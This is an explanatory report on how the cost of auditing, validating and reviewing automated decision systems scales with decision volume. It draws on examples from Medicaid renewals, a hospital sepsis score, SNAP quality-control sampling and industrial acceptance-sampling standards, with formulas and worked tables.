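# How the volume of automated decisions changes the cost and organisation of oversight

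## What does oversight consist of, and which of its costs grow with volume?

Public agencies and hospitals use software to decide who receives a benefit, which files an inspector opens and which patients a nurse sees first. A decision system is the software, rules and staff that together allocate something or sort cases into classes. Its volume is the number of decisions it makes in a given period. Oversight is the work of finding, explaining and correcting the system's errors, before and after it goes into use.

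Once the software is running, making another thousand decisions usually costs very little. The cost of overseeing them depends on the task, because only some oversight tasks have economies of scale, meaning that the cost per unit falls as volume rises. A team designs an audit method once, whether it covers ten thousand decisions or ten million, but rereading files takes a caseworker additional time for each one.

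### An eligibility check and a risk score

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, and a related programme, CHIP, covers children. The states run both and regularly check whether members still qualify. The broadcaster KSHB reported in 2023 that in many states a computer program first looks for people the state can re-enrol automatically. If someone's eligibility is unclear, the state sends them a form asking for more information.

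That year, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2023) told states that some of them were running the check on whole households. The program has to assess each person separately because children often qualify at higher family incomes than adults do. A state might have enough information to renew a child's coverage but still send the family a form covering everyone, then drop them all if nobody returned it. Thirty states reported the problem, according to the American Hospital Association (2023), and nearly 500,000 people were to regain their coverage.

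The Epic Sepsis Model, from the US health-records company Epic Systems, monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives every patient a score between 0 and 100 every fifteen minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. At one large academic centre, the first version missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They found it better than the first on every measure, though its performance varied between sites and it was still prone to false alarms.

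A cost per decision means little unless the unit is stated, and with a score like this it is not obvious what to count as a decision. The median patient received 11 scores at one of the four health systems and 93 at another. If a hospital spends 5 euros per patient on overseeing the tool, the same work costs 45 cents per score at the first and about 5 cents at the second. Apparent accuracy also depends on the unit. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on three hospitals around Boston, reports 6 false alerts for every true one when counting by patient and 24 when counting by prediction.

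### The tasks, from testing to appeals

A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets minimum oversight practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes similar demands of Canadian departments. The Canadian directive expressly covers rules-based systems, but the American memorandum excludes systems that run only on rules people have written. An eligibility check like Medicaid's, which mostly compares incomes with limits, would therefore probably fall outside the American definition even if a federal agency ran it.

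Before a system is used, staff test it by running it on past or trial cases and comparing its output with what turned out to be right. Where a vendor does not share its code and data, OMB has agencies query the service and observe the output. Local validation means doing this testing on data from the organisation that will use the system. A test elsewhere may not be enough. For example, in the study of the sepsis score by Wong and colleagues, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while another needed 37.

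After launch, oversight can include case review, in which a person examines individual decisions on their merits. For example, a caseworker rereads a refused application, or a nurse goes to look at the patient behind an alert. A statistical audit uses a sample or the system's records to estimate how often the system errs, overall or for particular groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes such an audit of the risk-profiling algorithm of DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency. An audit can show that one group fares worse than another without identifying anyone who received the wrong decision, while a case reviewer can find such a person and still miss the pattern.

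When either turns up something odd, someone has to investigate. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, describe a case at UW Health, a US hospital group whose clinicians use software to draft their notes. Monitoring showed that the accuracy of diagnosis coding had fallen from 79% to 35%, which coincided with a change of template. Staff redesigned the template and gave users more training.

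Correcting an error involves repairing its cause, which happens once, and putting things right for the people affected, which happens person by person. After New York wrongly dropped around 70,000 people from Medicaid, PBS reported that state workers would review eligibility within households by hand until contractors could create a permanent fix early the following year. Each case took staff time until the fix, after which the same error would take none.

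Appeals let people affected by a decision start a review. This can catch errors that no auditor was looking for, but only if someone notices the error and has the time to contest it.

### What each cost depends on

| The cost arises for | Typical oversight work |
|---|---|
| Each system, once | Designing the audit method, first impact assessment, legal advice, setting up an appeals procedure |
| Each software version | Repeating the tests, updating the impact assessment |
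| Each site | Local validation, choosing a threshold, training staff |
| Each month of use | Monitoring accuracy and drift (a change in accuracy over time), scheduled audits, user support |
| Each decision | Keeping records, case review where a person checks every case, explaining a refusal |
| Each error found | Investigation, repair, reinstatement or back payment |

Appeals fit the last row only roughly, because people also contest correct decisions, and a reviewer has to read those files too.

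The cost of overseeing new versions is easy to overlook because the product keeps its name. In Canada, a system that predates the directive becomes subject to it once a department significantly modifies the system, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Similarly, hospitals that use Epic's sepsis score cannot apply one version's test results to another. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations remained on the first. All four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied had also tuned the second version on their own past patients, so there were four variants to test.

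Rules can also move a task from one row to another. Under the Canadian directive, as it stood in April 2024, a department whose system has little impact on people publishes a general explanation of common results, which is a fixed cost. For systems with more serious effects, the department must explain every refusal to the client, so the cost grows with the number of refusals. Software alone may decide at the lowest impact level, but a person must make the final decision at the highest. Such rules therefore determine much of what will grow with volume before anyone buys software.

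A random statistical audit is the clearest case of oversight work that need not grow with volume. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the cost of an audit from the price of a human judgement, the error rate and the precision wanted, with no term for volume. Checking individual outputs takes more work as volume grows, even when software shortens each check. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, clinicians extracting data from patient records needed a median of 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with AI assistance, but they still had to check every patient's data. Computation for one more patient cost comparatively little, so expert verification became the main recurring input.

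### The cost function

Let F stand for the fixed cost, the part that stays the same whatever the volume. Let v stand for the variable cost, the amount that each further decision adds, and N for the volume. The total cost of oversight is then

C(N) = F + vN

and dividing by N gives the cost per decision:

C(N)/N = F/N + v

Suppose an agency spends 100,000 euros on its audit method and initial testing, and 2 euros on each decision.

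| Decisions (N) | Total cost, euros | Cost per decision, euros |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 12.00 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,100,000 | 2.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 20,100,000 | 2.01 |

As volume grows, F/N shrinks towards zero, so the cost per decision approaches v but cannot fall below it. Most of the saving comes early. At 50,000 decisions, F/N equals v and each decision costs 4 euros, which further growth can at most halve. An agency that already makes a million decisions can save at most another 10 cents per decision by growing.

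The agency can get below 2 euros per decision only by lowering v, which is an average over very unequal cases. If staff review 4% of decisions at 40 euros each, and correct errors in 0.5% of decisions at 80 euros each, then v = 0.04 × 40 + 0.005 × 80 = 2 euros. Higher volume alone doesn't change any of these four numbers. To lower v, the agency can review a smaller share of decisions, review them faster, or build a system that makes fewer errors.

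Sites and months need terms of their own. With S sites and T months of use, s for the cost of validating the system at one site and m for a month's monitoring there, the function becomes

C(N, S, T) = F + sS + mST + vN

With s = 20,000 euros, m = 1,000 euros and one year of use, a single site that makes a million decisions pays 2,132,000 euros, or 2.13 per decision. Fifty sites that make 20,000 decisions each pay a total of 3.7 million euros, or 3.70 per decision, for the same volume. If the system keeps growing by adding sites of that size, the cost per decision never drops below 3.60, because each new site adds 32,000 euros of validation and monitoring for its 20,000 decisions. Longer use spreads the one-off validation cost over more decisions, but monitoring costs recur every month, so their share of the cost per decision doesn't fall. The cost of oversight therefore depends a good deal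 on whether volume rises because one site handles more cases or because more sites join. A new version that every site must test adds a further cost that also grows with the number of sites.

Real costs do not rise so evenly with volume. Some fixed costs rise in steps, because an organisation hires when its team can take on no more work. Others appear because volume has grown. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of online platforms with more than 45 million users. In *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Qian (2026) proposes that scale brings economic benefits only while the additional costs of governance, validation and compliance stay below some threshold relative to the gains. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and has no field data on costs.

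Published figures often can't be used to test which costs grow with volume. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, a Korean evaluation of patient monitoring in intensive care, uses the developer's assumption of 1.2 million won (about 890 US dollars) per admission as the whole cost of the AI. This single figure doesn't separate the fixed cost F from the variable cost v, and applying it to every admission makes the calculated total rise in proportion to volume, however the actual costs behave.

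### Cheaper per decision, a smaller bill, better oversight

For the agency with a fixed cost of 100,000 euros and a variable cost of 2 euros per decision, growth from 10,000 to a million decisions cuts the cost per decision from 12 euros to 2.10 but multiplies the total bill by 17.5. A budget officer who has heard only about the cost per decision may expect the bill to fall. Growth alone raises the bill, but it falls if the agency lowers its fixed or variable cost enough to offset the growth, or if the new arrangement replaces something more expensive.

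Neither number measures quality. An agency can lower v by reviewing half as many cases, which reduces both the cost per decision and the bill, but staff will probably find fewer errors. Conversely, better oversight can raise costs and look like a budget overrun. In 2023, for example, states took on the work of reinstating people because CMS had told them to check their systems.

An uncorrected error may cost the agency nothing but harm a person who lost a benefit or a patient who didn't get treatment in time. A cost comparison that omits this harm will favour whichever form of oversight finds fewer errors. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents that hand some of their steps to people, accounts for errors by adding a penalty to the cost of automated and human steps. The penalty is multiplied by the expected number of errors in the steps the software takes alone. Handing fewer steps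 to people lowers the staff bill and raises the expected penalty.

The same calculation can be applied to the million decisions above. Suppose 2% are wrong, which makes 20,000 errors. Oversight at 2 euros per decision finds 60% of them and leaves 8,000, while oversight at 1 euro finds 30% and leaves 14,000. The cheaper version saves a million euros but leaves 6,000 more people with a wrong decision, so it is worth it only if an uncorrected error does less than about 167 euros' worth of harm. That may be true of a reminder letter that arrives a week late, but it is hard to believe of a wrong decision about a child's health insurance. People will dispute any estimate of the harm, and money is an awkward measure for some of it, but leaving harm out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero.

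Costs can also disappear from an organisation's books because somebody else now does the work. In 2023, some states already held the information they needed to renew a child's coverage but still sent the parents a form asking for it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that an organisation can similarly reduce its number of grievances by making it harder to complain, which improves the figures without making the outcomes more just. This would lower v in the cost function and so look like a saving. OMB tells agencies to design appeals that place no unnecessary burden on the individual.

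Inside an organisation, oversight work tends to fall to staff or be charged to a budget line that nobody attributes to the tool. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, cite an academic health system that gave note-drafting software to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent added cost per user, while a ten-person team handled implementation, training and support. They want hospitals to count engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight as well as the vendor's bill. Wang and Wang also distinguish between the work people do, the value of that labour and the cash an organisation spends. They argue that a saved minute becomes a budget saving only if it changes overtime, staffing, throughput or another resource that the hospital can release or redeploy.

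Some of the checking moves to staff, but how much is less certain. At UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 word-level edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 patient encounters, but they did not measure how long the edits took. In contrast, a controlled study in German ophthalmology found that documentation became more efficient and the amount of revision did not rise significantly against the comparison group, though senior doctors still reviewed the notes. An organisation that wants to claim a saving has to time the checking as well as the drafting.

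## How many decisions must be checked as the total grows?

An agency that wants to estimate only its system's overall error rate need not check more decisions as volume grows, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and very little on the total number of decisions. If the agency also wants to assess each office, learn about rare errors, or detect a fault on the day it begins, it needs more reviews, and for some of these purposes the number rises in proportion to volume.

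### The size of a random sample

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. Staff draw cases from a complete list, review each one on its merits and count the errors. The share of errors in the sample is an estimate of the share among all decisions. Appeals can't replace the random sample, because people who contest a decision differ from those who don't.

The required number of reviews is

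n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate and e the margin of error, both written as fractions. The product p(1 − p) measures how much individual cases vary, and it would be zero if every decision were right. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and sets the confidence level at 95%: if the agency drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give an estimate within e of the true rate. For an error rate near 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n = 3.8416 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825.

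The volume N doesn't appear in this formula, which assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. When the sample is a larger part, fewer decisions remain unknown, and the finite-population correction reduces the number of reviews to

n / (1 + (n − 1)/N)

For 10,000 decisions this gives about 1,543. If each review costs 50 euros, the audit costs the following:

| Decisions (N) | Reviews | Cost of reviews, euros | Cost per decision, euros |
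|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,543 | 77,150 | 7.72 |
| 100,000 | 1,792 | 89,600 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,822 | 91,100 | 0.09 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,825 | 91,250 | 0.009 |

Going from 10,000 decisions to a million adds only 279 reviews. Halving the margin to half a point has a much larger effect, quadrupling n to about 7,300. The agency also has to guess p in advance, and if the true rate turns out to be 10%, the same one-point margin takes about 3,460 reviews.

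A fixed margin of error in percentage points covers more decisions as volume grows. One point is 100 decisions out of 10,000 but 10,000 out of a million. Checking a sample also leaves most errors unfound. If 5% of a million decisions are wrong, reviewers who check a sample of 1,822 will find about 91 of the 50,000 errors.

### Sites, groups and drift

Suppose the million decisions come from 50 sites with 20,000 each. A single sample of 1,822 contains about 36 cases per site, so the margin for any one site is around seven points, too wide to distinguish a good site from a bad one. Estimating every site's error rate to within one point takes 1,672 reviews per site, about 83,600 in total, and raises the cost from 9 cents to 4.18 euros per decision. As with local validation, adding more sites of this size doesn't lower the cost per decision. If the agency accepts a margin of three points, it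 needs about 201 reviews per site, which costs 50 cents per decision. Quality control in US food assistance also samples each state separately.

A group that makes up 1% of applicants contributes about 18 cases to the sample of 1,822, and at a 5% error rate about one of them will be wrong. To estimate the group's error rate more precisely, the agency has to draw extra cases from that group and then weight the results so that the group doesn't count for too much in the overall figure. Comparing two groups takes even more reviews because both estimates are uncertain. Staff need about 3,650 reviews in each group to estimate the difference between two error rates near 5% to within one percentage point.

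However, the number of groups an agency wants to examine need not grow with volume. Measuring twenty equally large groups to within one point each costs 1.76 euros per decision at a volume of one million and 0.18 euros at ten million. Sampling by group costs more than taking a single overall sample, but the cost per decision still falls as volume grows.

Drift makes an old estimate unreliable, so the agency has to repeat the sample. A new sample every month, accurate to within one percentage point, takes about 21,400 reviews a year for a million decisions a year and costs 1.07 euros per decision. At ten million decisions, the cost falls to 11 cents per decision. A cheaper option is to spread the annual sample over the year, at about 152 reviews a month. The annual estimate is still accurate to within one point if the error rate is steady, but each monthly estimate has a margin of about 3.5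 points. A rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% could go unnoticed for several months.

### Rare errors

A margin of one point is no use for an error that affects one decision in a thousand. The margin has to shrink with the rate. In the example above, one point was a fifth of the 5% error rate. Keeping that proportion, e = p/5, turns the formula into

n ≈ 96 × (1 − p)/p

Measuring an error rate of 1% then takes about 9,500 reviews, and measuring a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000. For a million decisions, the finite-population correction lowers the second number to about 87,500, or 4.38 euros in review costs per decision made. If an agency cuts its error rate from 5% to 0.1%, measuring the new rate with the same relative precision therefore costs about fifty times as much.

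Often the agency only needs to know that the error rate is below some limit, which it can estimate with the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen decisions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if staff review n decisions and find no errors, the agency can put an upper bound of about 3/n on the error rate with 95% confidence. The bound is 1% after 300 reviews without an error and 0.1% after 3,000.

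In a large system, even a low bound on the error rate can allow many wrong decisions. If 1,825 reviews turn up no error, the bound is 0.16%, or about 1,640 decisions in a million. To be confident that no more than K of its N decisions are wrong, the agency needs 3N/K reviews without an error, so the number of reviews rises in proportion to N. With K = 100, staff must review 300 decisions out of 10,000, or 30,000 out of a million. Both are 3% of the total, so review costs 1.50 euros per decision made, at any volume.

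### A sample size that balances two costs

So far the agency has chosen its precision in advance and kept it. This is a little odd, because a better estimate is worth more when more decisions depend on it. Let c be the cost of a review, and let k/n be the average loss per decision that results from knowing the error rate only imprecisely. The total cost is then

cn + kN/n

The first term rises with the sample size and the second falls. The total is lowest where its derivative, c − kN/n², equals zero, which gives

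n* = √(kN/c)

At this point both terms equal √(ckN), so the total is 2√(ckN) and the cost per decision is 2√(ck/N). If volume quadruples, the best sample doubles in size, the total cost doubles and the cost per decision halves. With c = 50 euros and k = 200 euros, for example:

| Decisions (N) | Best sample (n*) | Reviews plus loss, euros | Cost per decision, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.40 |
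| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 0.20 |
| 4,000,000 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 0.10 |

The result depends on the loss falling as 1/n. This holds if the loss grows with the square of the estimation error, because the variance of an estimated error rate is p(1 − p)/n. It also holds approximately when the agency uses the audit to decide whether to keep or replace a system. With a larger sample, wrong choices are less likely, and those that remain tend to do less harm because the two options are closer in value. The probability of a wrong choice and the average harm it does each shrink roughly as 1/√n, so their product, the expected loss, shrinks roughly as 1/n.

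Other assumptions are easier to violate. The formula assumes that all N decisions share one error rate, which stays the same while the agency relies on the estimate. It also assumes that reviewers judge correctly, that the agency acts on what they find, and that k doesn't change as volume grows. If 50 equal sites each need their own estimate, the total cost rises by a factor of √50, so a million decisions cost 1.41 euros each instead of 20 cents. A lower c, perhaps because software labels the sampled cases, makes every sample cheaper but doesn't change how the sample size grows with N.

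Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, show that the best trial size also grows roughly with the square root of the total number of patients. A trial compares two treatments, and all remaining patients then receive the one that did better. A larger trial makes this choice more reliable but gives more patients a treatment that may be worse. This drawback takes the place of the review cost c. In one example there are 100 patients in all, the standard treatment works half the time, and every success rate for the new one is equally likely beforehand. The best trial has 9 patients, and the square-root approximation gives √100 = 10. For 10,000 patients it would give 100. According to the paper, trial designers have very rarely used this approach.

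Stallard and colleagues also cover the case where N is unknown because a new treatment could replace the old one at any time. They replace N with the expected number of patients until that happens. For a decision system, the equivalent is the number of decisions the current version will make before an update or drift makes the audit out of date. An agency with a million decisions a year and a new version every three months should therefore base each audit on 250,000 decisions. In the example with k = 200, it would carry out four audits of 1,000 reviews a year rather than one of 2,000.

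At low volumes, it may be best not to audit at all. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* gives an example in which the best choice for a population under about 3,000 is to approve the new treatment on existing beliefs, without a trial. The same can happen with an audit, because setting one up has a fixed cost that the formula above leaves out. For a small agency, this cost may exceed anything the audit could save.

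### How many decisions a fault affects before someone catches it

An estimate of last year's error rate does little to help people affected by a fault that starts today. Let V be the number of decisions a system makes each day, and let s now be the number reviewed at random each day. Suppose a fault affects a fixed share f of decisions, and reviewers recognise every affected case they see.

Each review then has a probability f of finding the fault, so it takes 1/f reviews on average, or 1/(fs) days. Meanwhile the system makes fV faulty decisions a day. The expected number of faulty decisions up to the first one caught is

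fV × 1/(fs) = V/s

The average number of people who receive a faulty decision before reviewers find the fault does not depend on f, the share of decisions affected. With 10,000 decisions and 100 reviews a day, a fault that affects 10% of decisions produces 1,000 faulty ones a day, and reviewers find it in a tenth of a day on average. A fault that affects 0.1% produces 10 a day and takes an average of ten days to find. About 100 people receive a faulty decision in both cases, because staff review one decision in 100 and so see, on average, one faulty decision in 100. By the rule of three, there is a 5% chance that the number of people affected reaches about 300.

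If the system grows to a million decisions a day and staff still review 100, the expected number of faulty decisions rises to 10,000. To hold that number at H, the agency needs s = V/H reviews a day, which grows in proportion to the volume V. If each review costs c, the cost of review per automated decision is c/H. With c = 50 euros and H = 100, that is 50 cents whether the system makes ten thousand decisions a day or a million, so this kind of oversight has no economies of scale.

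The number will usually be higher than V/s. If reviewers recognise the fault only half the time, the number doubles. If they take a week to reach the sampled cases, another week of faulty decisions goes out, and a common fault does more harm in that week than a rare one. Faulty decisions also continue after the first discovery until someone stops or repairs the system.

The assumption that one case is enough to reveal a fault is also strong. A reviewer may recognise at once that the software has used last year's income limit. But if a model has become somewhat worse at predicting, its new errors may look just like its old ones, and staff can notice only that there are more of them. Suppose the usual error rate is 5% and the fault adds one point. By the sample-size formula, about 1,825 reviews give a margin of error equal to that rise, and roughly an even chance of noticing it. At 100 reviews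 a day, that takes 18 days, during which a system making 10,000 decisions a day produces about 1,800 additional errors. A fault that adds two points takes under five days to notice and causes about 900. The share of decisions affected no longer cancels out, and the smaller fault does more total harm, but the harm still grows with V/s.

The square-root rule and this result lead to different conclusions because the first puts a price on harm and the second puts a ceiling on it. Suppose the agency sets a price here too. Let r be the average number of new faults per day and h the cost of one faulty decision. Reviews and harm together cost

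cs + rhV/s

per day, which has the same form as before, so the best number of daily reviews is √(rhV/c). With one fault every 100 days, h = 200 euros and c = 50 euros, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day needs 20 reviews, and one that makes a million needs 200. The combined cost falls from 20 cents per decision to 2 cents. But each fault now produces 5,000 faulty decisions before it is caught, up from 500. Keeping the number at 500 would take 2,000 reviews a day.

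This calculation assumes that faults start equally often at any volume, which is plausible for mistakes in a single program but less so if growth brings in new offices and new kinds of applicant. An agency may also decide that 5,000 faulty decisions are too many, whatever the calculation gives, if it can't undo the harm they do.

### Acceptance sampling in industry

Manufacturers have long checked goods by sample. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests random items from a batch, called a lot, and accepts or rejects the whole lot according to how many fail. The international standard for this method, ISO 2859-1, descends from a US military standard (Vandenbemden, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026). The last major version of the military standard was the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), and the current edition of the international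 one is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). Both standards cover records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so an agency could treat a month's benefit decisions as a lot.

The sample grows with the lot, but much more slowly. These rows come from QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023), which predates the current edition, and apply to the usual level of inspection, level II:

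| Items in the lot | Sample | Share of the largest lot in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 501 to 1,200 | 80 | 6.7% |
| 3,201 to 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 35,001 to 150,000 | 500 | 0.33% |
| 150,001 to 500,000 | 800 | 0.16% |
| 500,001 and over | 1,250 | no largest lot |

When a lot grows from 10,000 decisions to 500,000, the sample grows fourfold. The square-root rule would increase it about sevenfold, while keeping a fixed margin of error of one percentage point at a 5% error rate would require only 18% more reviews.

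An inspector doesn't need a larger sample from a larger lot just to keep the risk of a wrong verdict constant. *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes how to calculate a plan from the risks instead of using the tables. The user picks two error rates, decides how likely the plan should be to accept a lot at each, and solves for the sample size and the number of failures to allow. For large lots, the required sample size hardly depends on lot size. The distance between the two error rates matters far more. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans* with a lot of 500, a plan that accepts about 95% of lots with 5% defects and only about 20% of lots with 15% defects needs a sample of 51. If the second rate is 8% instead, the plan needs a sample of 226, nearly half the lot. The larger samples in the ISO table therefore give a more reliable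 verdict where more items depend on it, which is also the reasoning behind the square-root rule.

Acceptance sampling is used to accept or reject a whole lot, and it can be quite imprecise. In an example from GMPSOP's *Sampling Plan*, an inspector takes 200 units from a lot of 4,000 and accepts the lot if no more than 10 fail. The acceptance quality limit, the highest average defect rate that counts as satisfactory, is 2.5%. A lot at that limit passes almost 99% of the time, but a lot with a 5% defect rate passes about 58% of the time. If the units were benefit decisions, the second lot would contain 200 wrong decisions.

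The standards compensate for this by tracking results across a series of lots. Under the 1989 rules, inspectors switch to tighter limits when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and they may switch to smaller samples after ten passes if other conditions hold. The 2026 edition also lets them skip randomly chosen lots from a producer with a consistently good record. This saves reviews as long as quality is stable, but an agency that skips a month's decisions after a good year may miss a fault in the next software version.

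The number of lots matters as much as the sample size for each. ISO intends the method for lots from one producer and one production process. Where there are several, it applies the method to each separately, so fifty offices with different staff and practices would need fifty series of samples. Dividing the year into shorter lots also increases the number of reviews. If an agency treats a year's million decisions as one lot, it reviews 1,250 of them, at a cost of 6 cents per decision, but it may not learn of a January fault until the end of the year. If it treats each of 250 working days as a lot of 4,000, it reviews 200 a day and 50,000 a year, at 2.50 euros per decision.

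Finally, a failed sample creates more work. A factory can send a bad lot back to its supplier, but an agency has to put its own decisions right. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes the usual procedure for such cases, in which staff inspect every remaining item in a failed lot and correct the defective ones. If P is the probability that a lot passes, the average number of reviews per lot is

n + (1 − P)(N − n)

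In the 4,000-unit example, this comes to about 250 reviews when 2.5% of decisions are wrong. When 5% are wrong, it comes to about 1,800, because more than 40% of the lots fail. Brown and Rutemiller, in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, likewise include the expected share of rejected lots when they calculate the long-term cost of inspection. An agency that budgets only for the 200 sampled cases would have too few reviewers when its system starts making more errors.

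## Where have a few reviews, or one analysis, served millions of decisions?

SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps Americans on low incomes buy food. In the 2023 fiscal year it served an average of 22.3 million households a month and paid out about 90 billion dollars. State caseworkers and eligibility software together determine who qualifies and for how much. To estimate how much of the money is paid in the wrong amounts, the states review about 46,000 cases a year in depth, roughly one for every 485 households.

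### How SNAP measures its errors

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme, but the states carry out most of the quality control. Each month, every state draws one sample from the households receiving SNAP and another from those it has refused, suspended or cut off, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). State reviewers then work out what each household in the first sample should have received. USDA's *Information Collection* (2026) says they use the case file, data matches, documents, and interviews with the household and other people who know its circumstances. Reviewers may not replace a difficult household with an easier one.

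A payment counts as an error if it differs from the correct amount by more than a set tolerance, which was $54 in 2023 and is $58 in 2026. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid, so it is a share of dollars rather than of households. It includes honest mistakes by either side as well as fraud. The national rate was 11.68% in 2023. For 2025 it was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in improper payments, according to USDA (2026).

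The payment error rate doesn't include eligible families whom a state wrongly turns away. Those cases belong to the second sample, which has its own measure, the case and procedural error rate. That rate was 44.52% in 2023, but it also counts cases in which the state broke a procedural rule, so it doesn't mean that 44% of those households should have received benefits.

States have an interest in reporting few errors, so federal staff review some of their cases again. In 2023 they completed 17,311 of these second reviews, more than a third as many as the states had completed. The official national error rate was 11.68%, compared with the 11.02% the states had reported. The rate rose from 5.40% to 6.71% in Nevada and from 29.10% to 35.70% in New Jersey. USDA published no national rate for 2015 and 2016, after a series of reviews of the integrity of the states' quality control.

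Some reviews also remain unfinished, for example because reviewers can't reach a household. The states completed about 84% of the required reviews in 2023, and Texas completed only 71%. Federal staff have to estimate the errors in the missing cases. If those households differ from the rest, a larger sample won't correct the result.

### The size of the sample

The number of reviews depends on a state's average monthly caseload. The current federal rule, in eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*, lets states choose between a standard sample and a smaller one. A state that chooses the smaller one must promise not to challenge its error rate on the ground that the sample was too small.

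| Standard sample: caseload | Cases per year | Smaller sample: caseload | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 300 | Under 12,942 | 300 |
| 10,000 to 59,999 | 300 + 0.042 × (N − 10,000) | 12,942 to 59,999 | 300 + 0.0153 × (N − 12,941) |
| 60,000 and over | 2,400 | 60,000 and over | 1,020 |

These minimums have not changed since at least 2014, when USDA's *§ 275.11 Sampling* had the same two schedules. In 2023, Idaho selected the most cases of any state, 1,405, which is well below 2,400, so all the states apparently preferred the smaller sample.

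Under either schedule the required sample stops growing at 60,000 households, whereas in the acceptance-sampling tables it grows until lots reach half a million items. A state with three million households therefore has the same minimum as one with 60,000. The 2023 figures for the states with the smallest and the largest caseloads show the effect:

| | Wyoming | California |
|---|---|---|
| Households in an average month | 14,341 | 2,989,146 |
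| Cases selected in the year | 328 | 1,315 |
| Cases selected per household | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2,273 |
| Reviews completed | 303 | 907 |
| Official payment error rate | 5.19% | 13.40% |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.8% to 8.5% | 10.9% to 15.9% |

California serves about 208 times as many households as Wyoming but selected only four times as many cases for review. Its estimate is still more precise than Wyoming's. Each review examines one household in one month, so the ratios are even smaller when measured against monthly payments, at about 1 in 525 for Wyoming and 1 in 27,000 for California.

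Most of the 46,000 reviews exist because each state needs its own rate. Together, the federal and state reviews estimate the national rate to within about half a percentage point. Around 4,000 reviews would be enough to estimate the national rate alone to within one percentage point.

### What the reviews cost

In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), USDA breaks down the time for one review of a household that receives benefits. State staff spend 8.4 hours: 3 on the case record, 3.5 on the field investigation, 0.5 on the interview, 0.9 on identifying discrepancies and 0.5 on analysing the error. The household spends another half hour. For the expected 46,418 reviews a year, the states need about 390,000 staff hours, the work of some 217 people at 1,800 hours each.

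The second sample takes less time per case. USDA's notice on refusals and terminations, also titled *Information Collection* (2026), puts the total at about 121,600 hours for 38,303 cases, or 3.2 hours each.

Planning takes very little time by comparison. PolicyRisk's *Comments Invited on SNAP Quality Control Reporting Updates* (2026) summarises a third USDA notice, which covers tasks such as sampling plans, arbitration when a state disputes a federal finding, and appeals against penalties. Together these take about 2,500 hours a year across 53 state agencies, including 20 hours per agency for the sampling plan. The economies of scale in SNAP's quality control therefore come from the cap on the number of reviews, and have little to do with spreading the time spent designing an audit over more cases.

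There is no exact figure for the cost in dollars. In *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, an analysis for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) estimate it at about $100 million a year. They start from nine hours per review at a social worker's median wage of $32.47, then scale this up because wages made up only 18.6% of total costs in six large states. For the 53,312 reviews they assume, these inputs give $84 million, not the $92 million in their footnote. They also cite an estimate of $108.5 million from earlier USDA research.

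Dividing 84 and 108.5 million dollars by 22.3 million households gives 3.80 to 4.90 dollars per household per year, or 31 to 41 cents per monthly payment, which is about a tenth of a percent of the benefits. Counting only wages, at 8.4 hours per review, would lower the cost to 57 cents per household per year, so the estimate depends heavily on what one includes as overhead.

States also vary widely around the average. At 8.4 hours per completed review, Wyoming spends nearly 11 minutes of staff time per household served and California about 9 seconds. If a review costs 1,571 dollars everywhere, as Bauer and Schanzenbach's inputs imply, Wyoming spends 33 dollars per household and California 48 cents.

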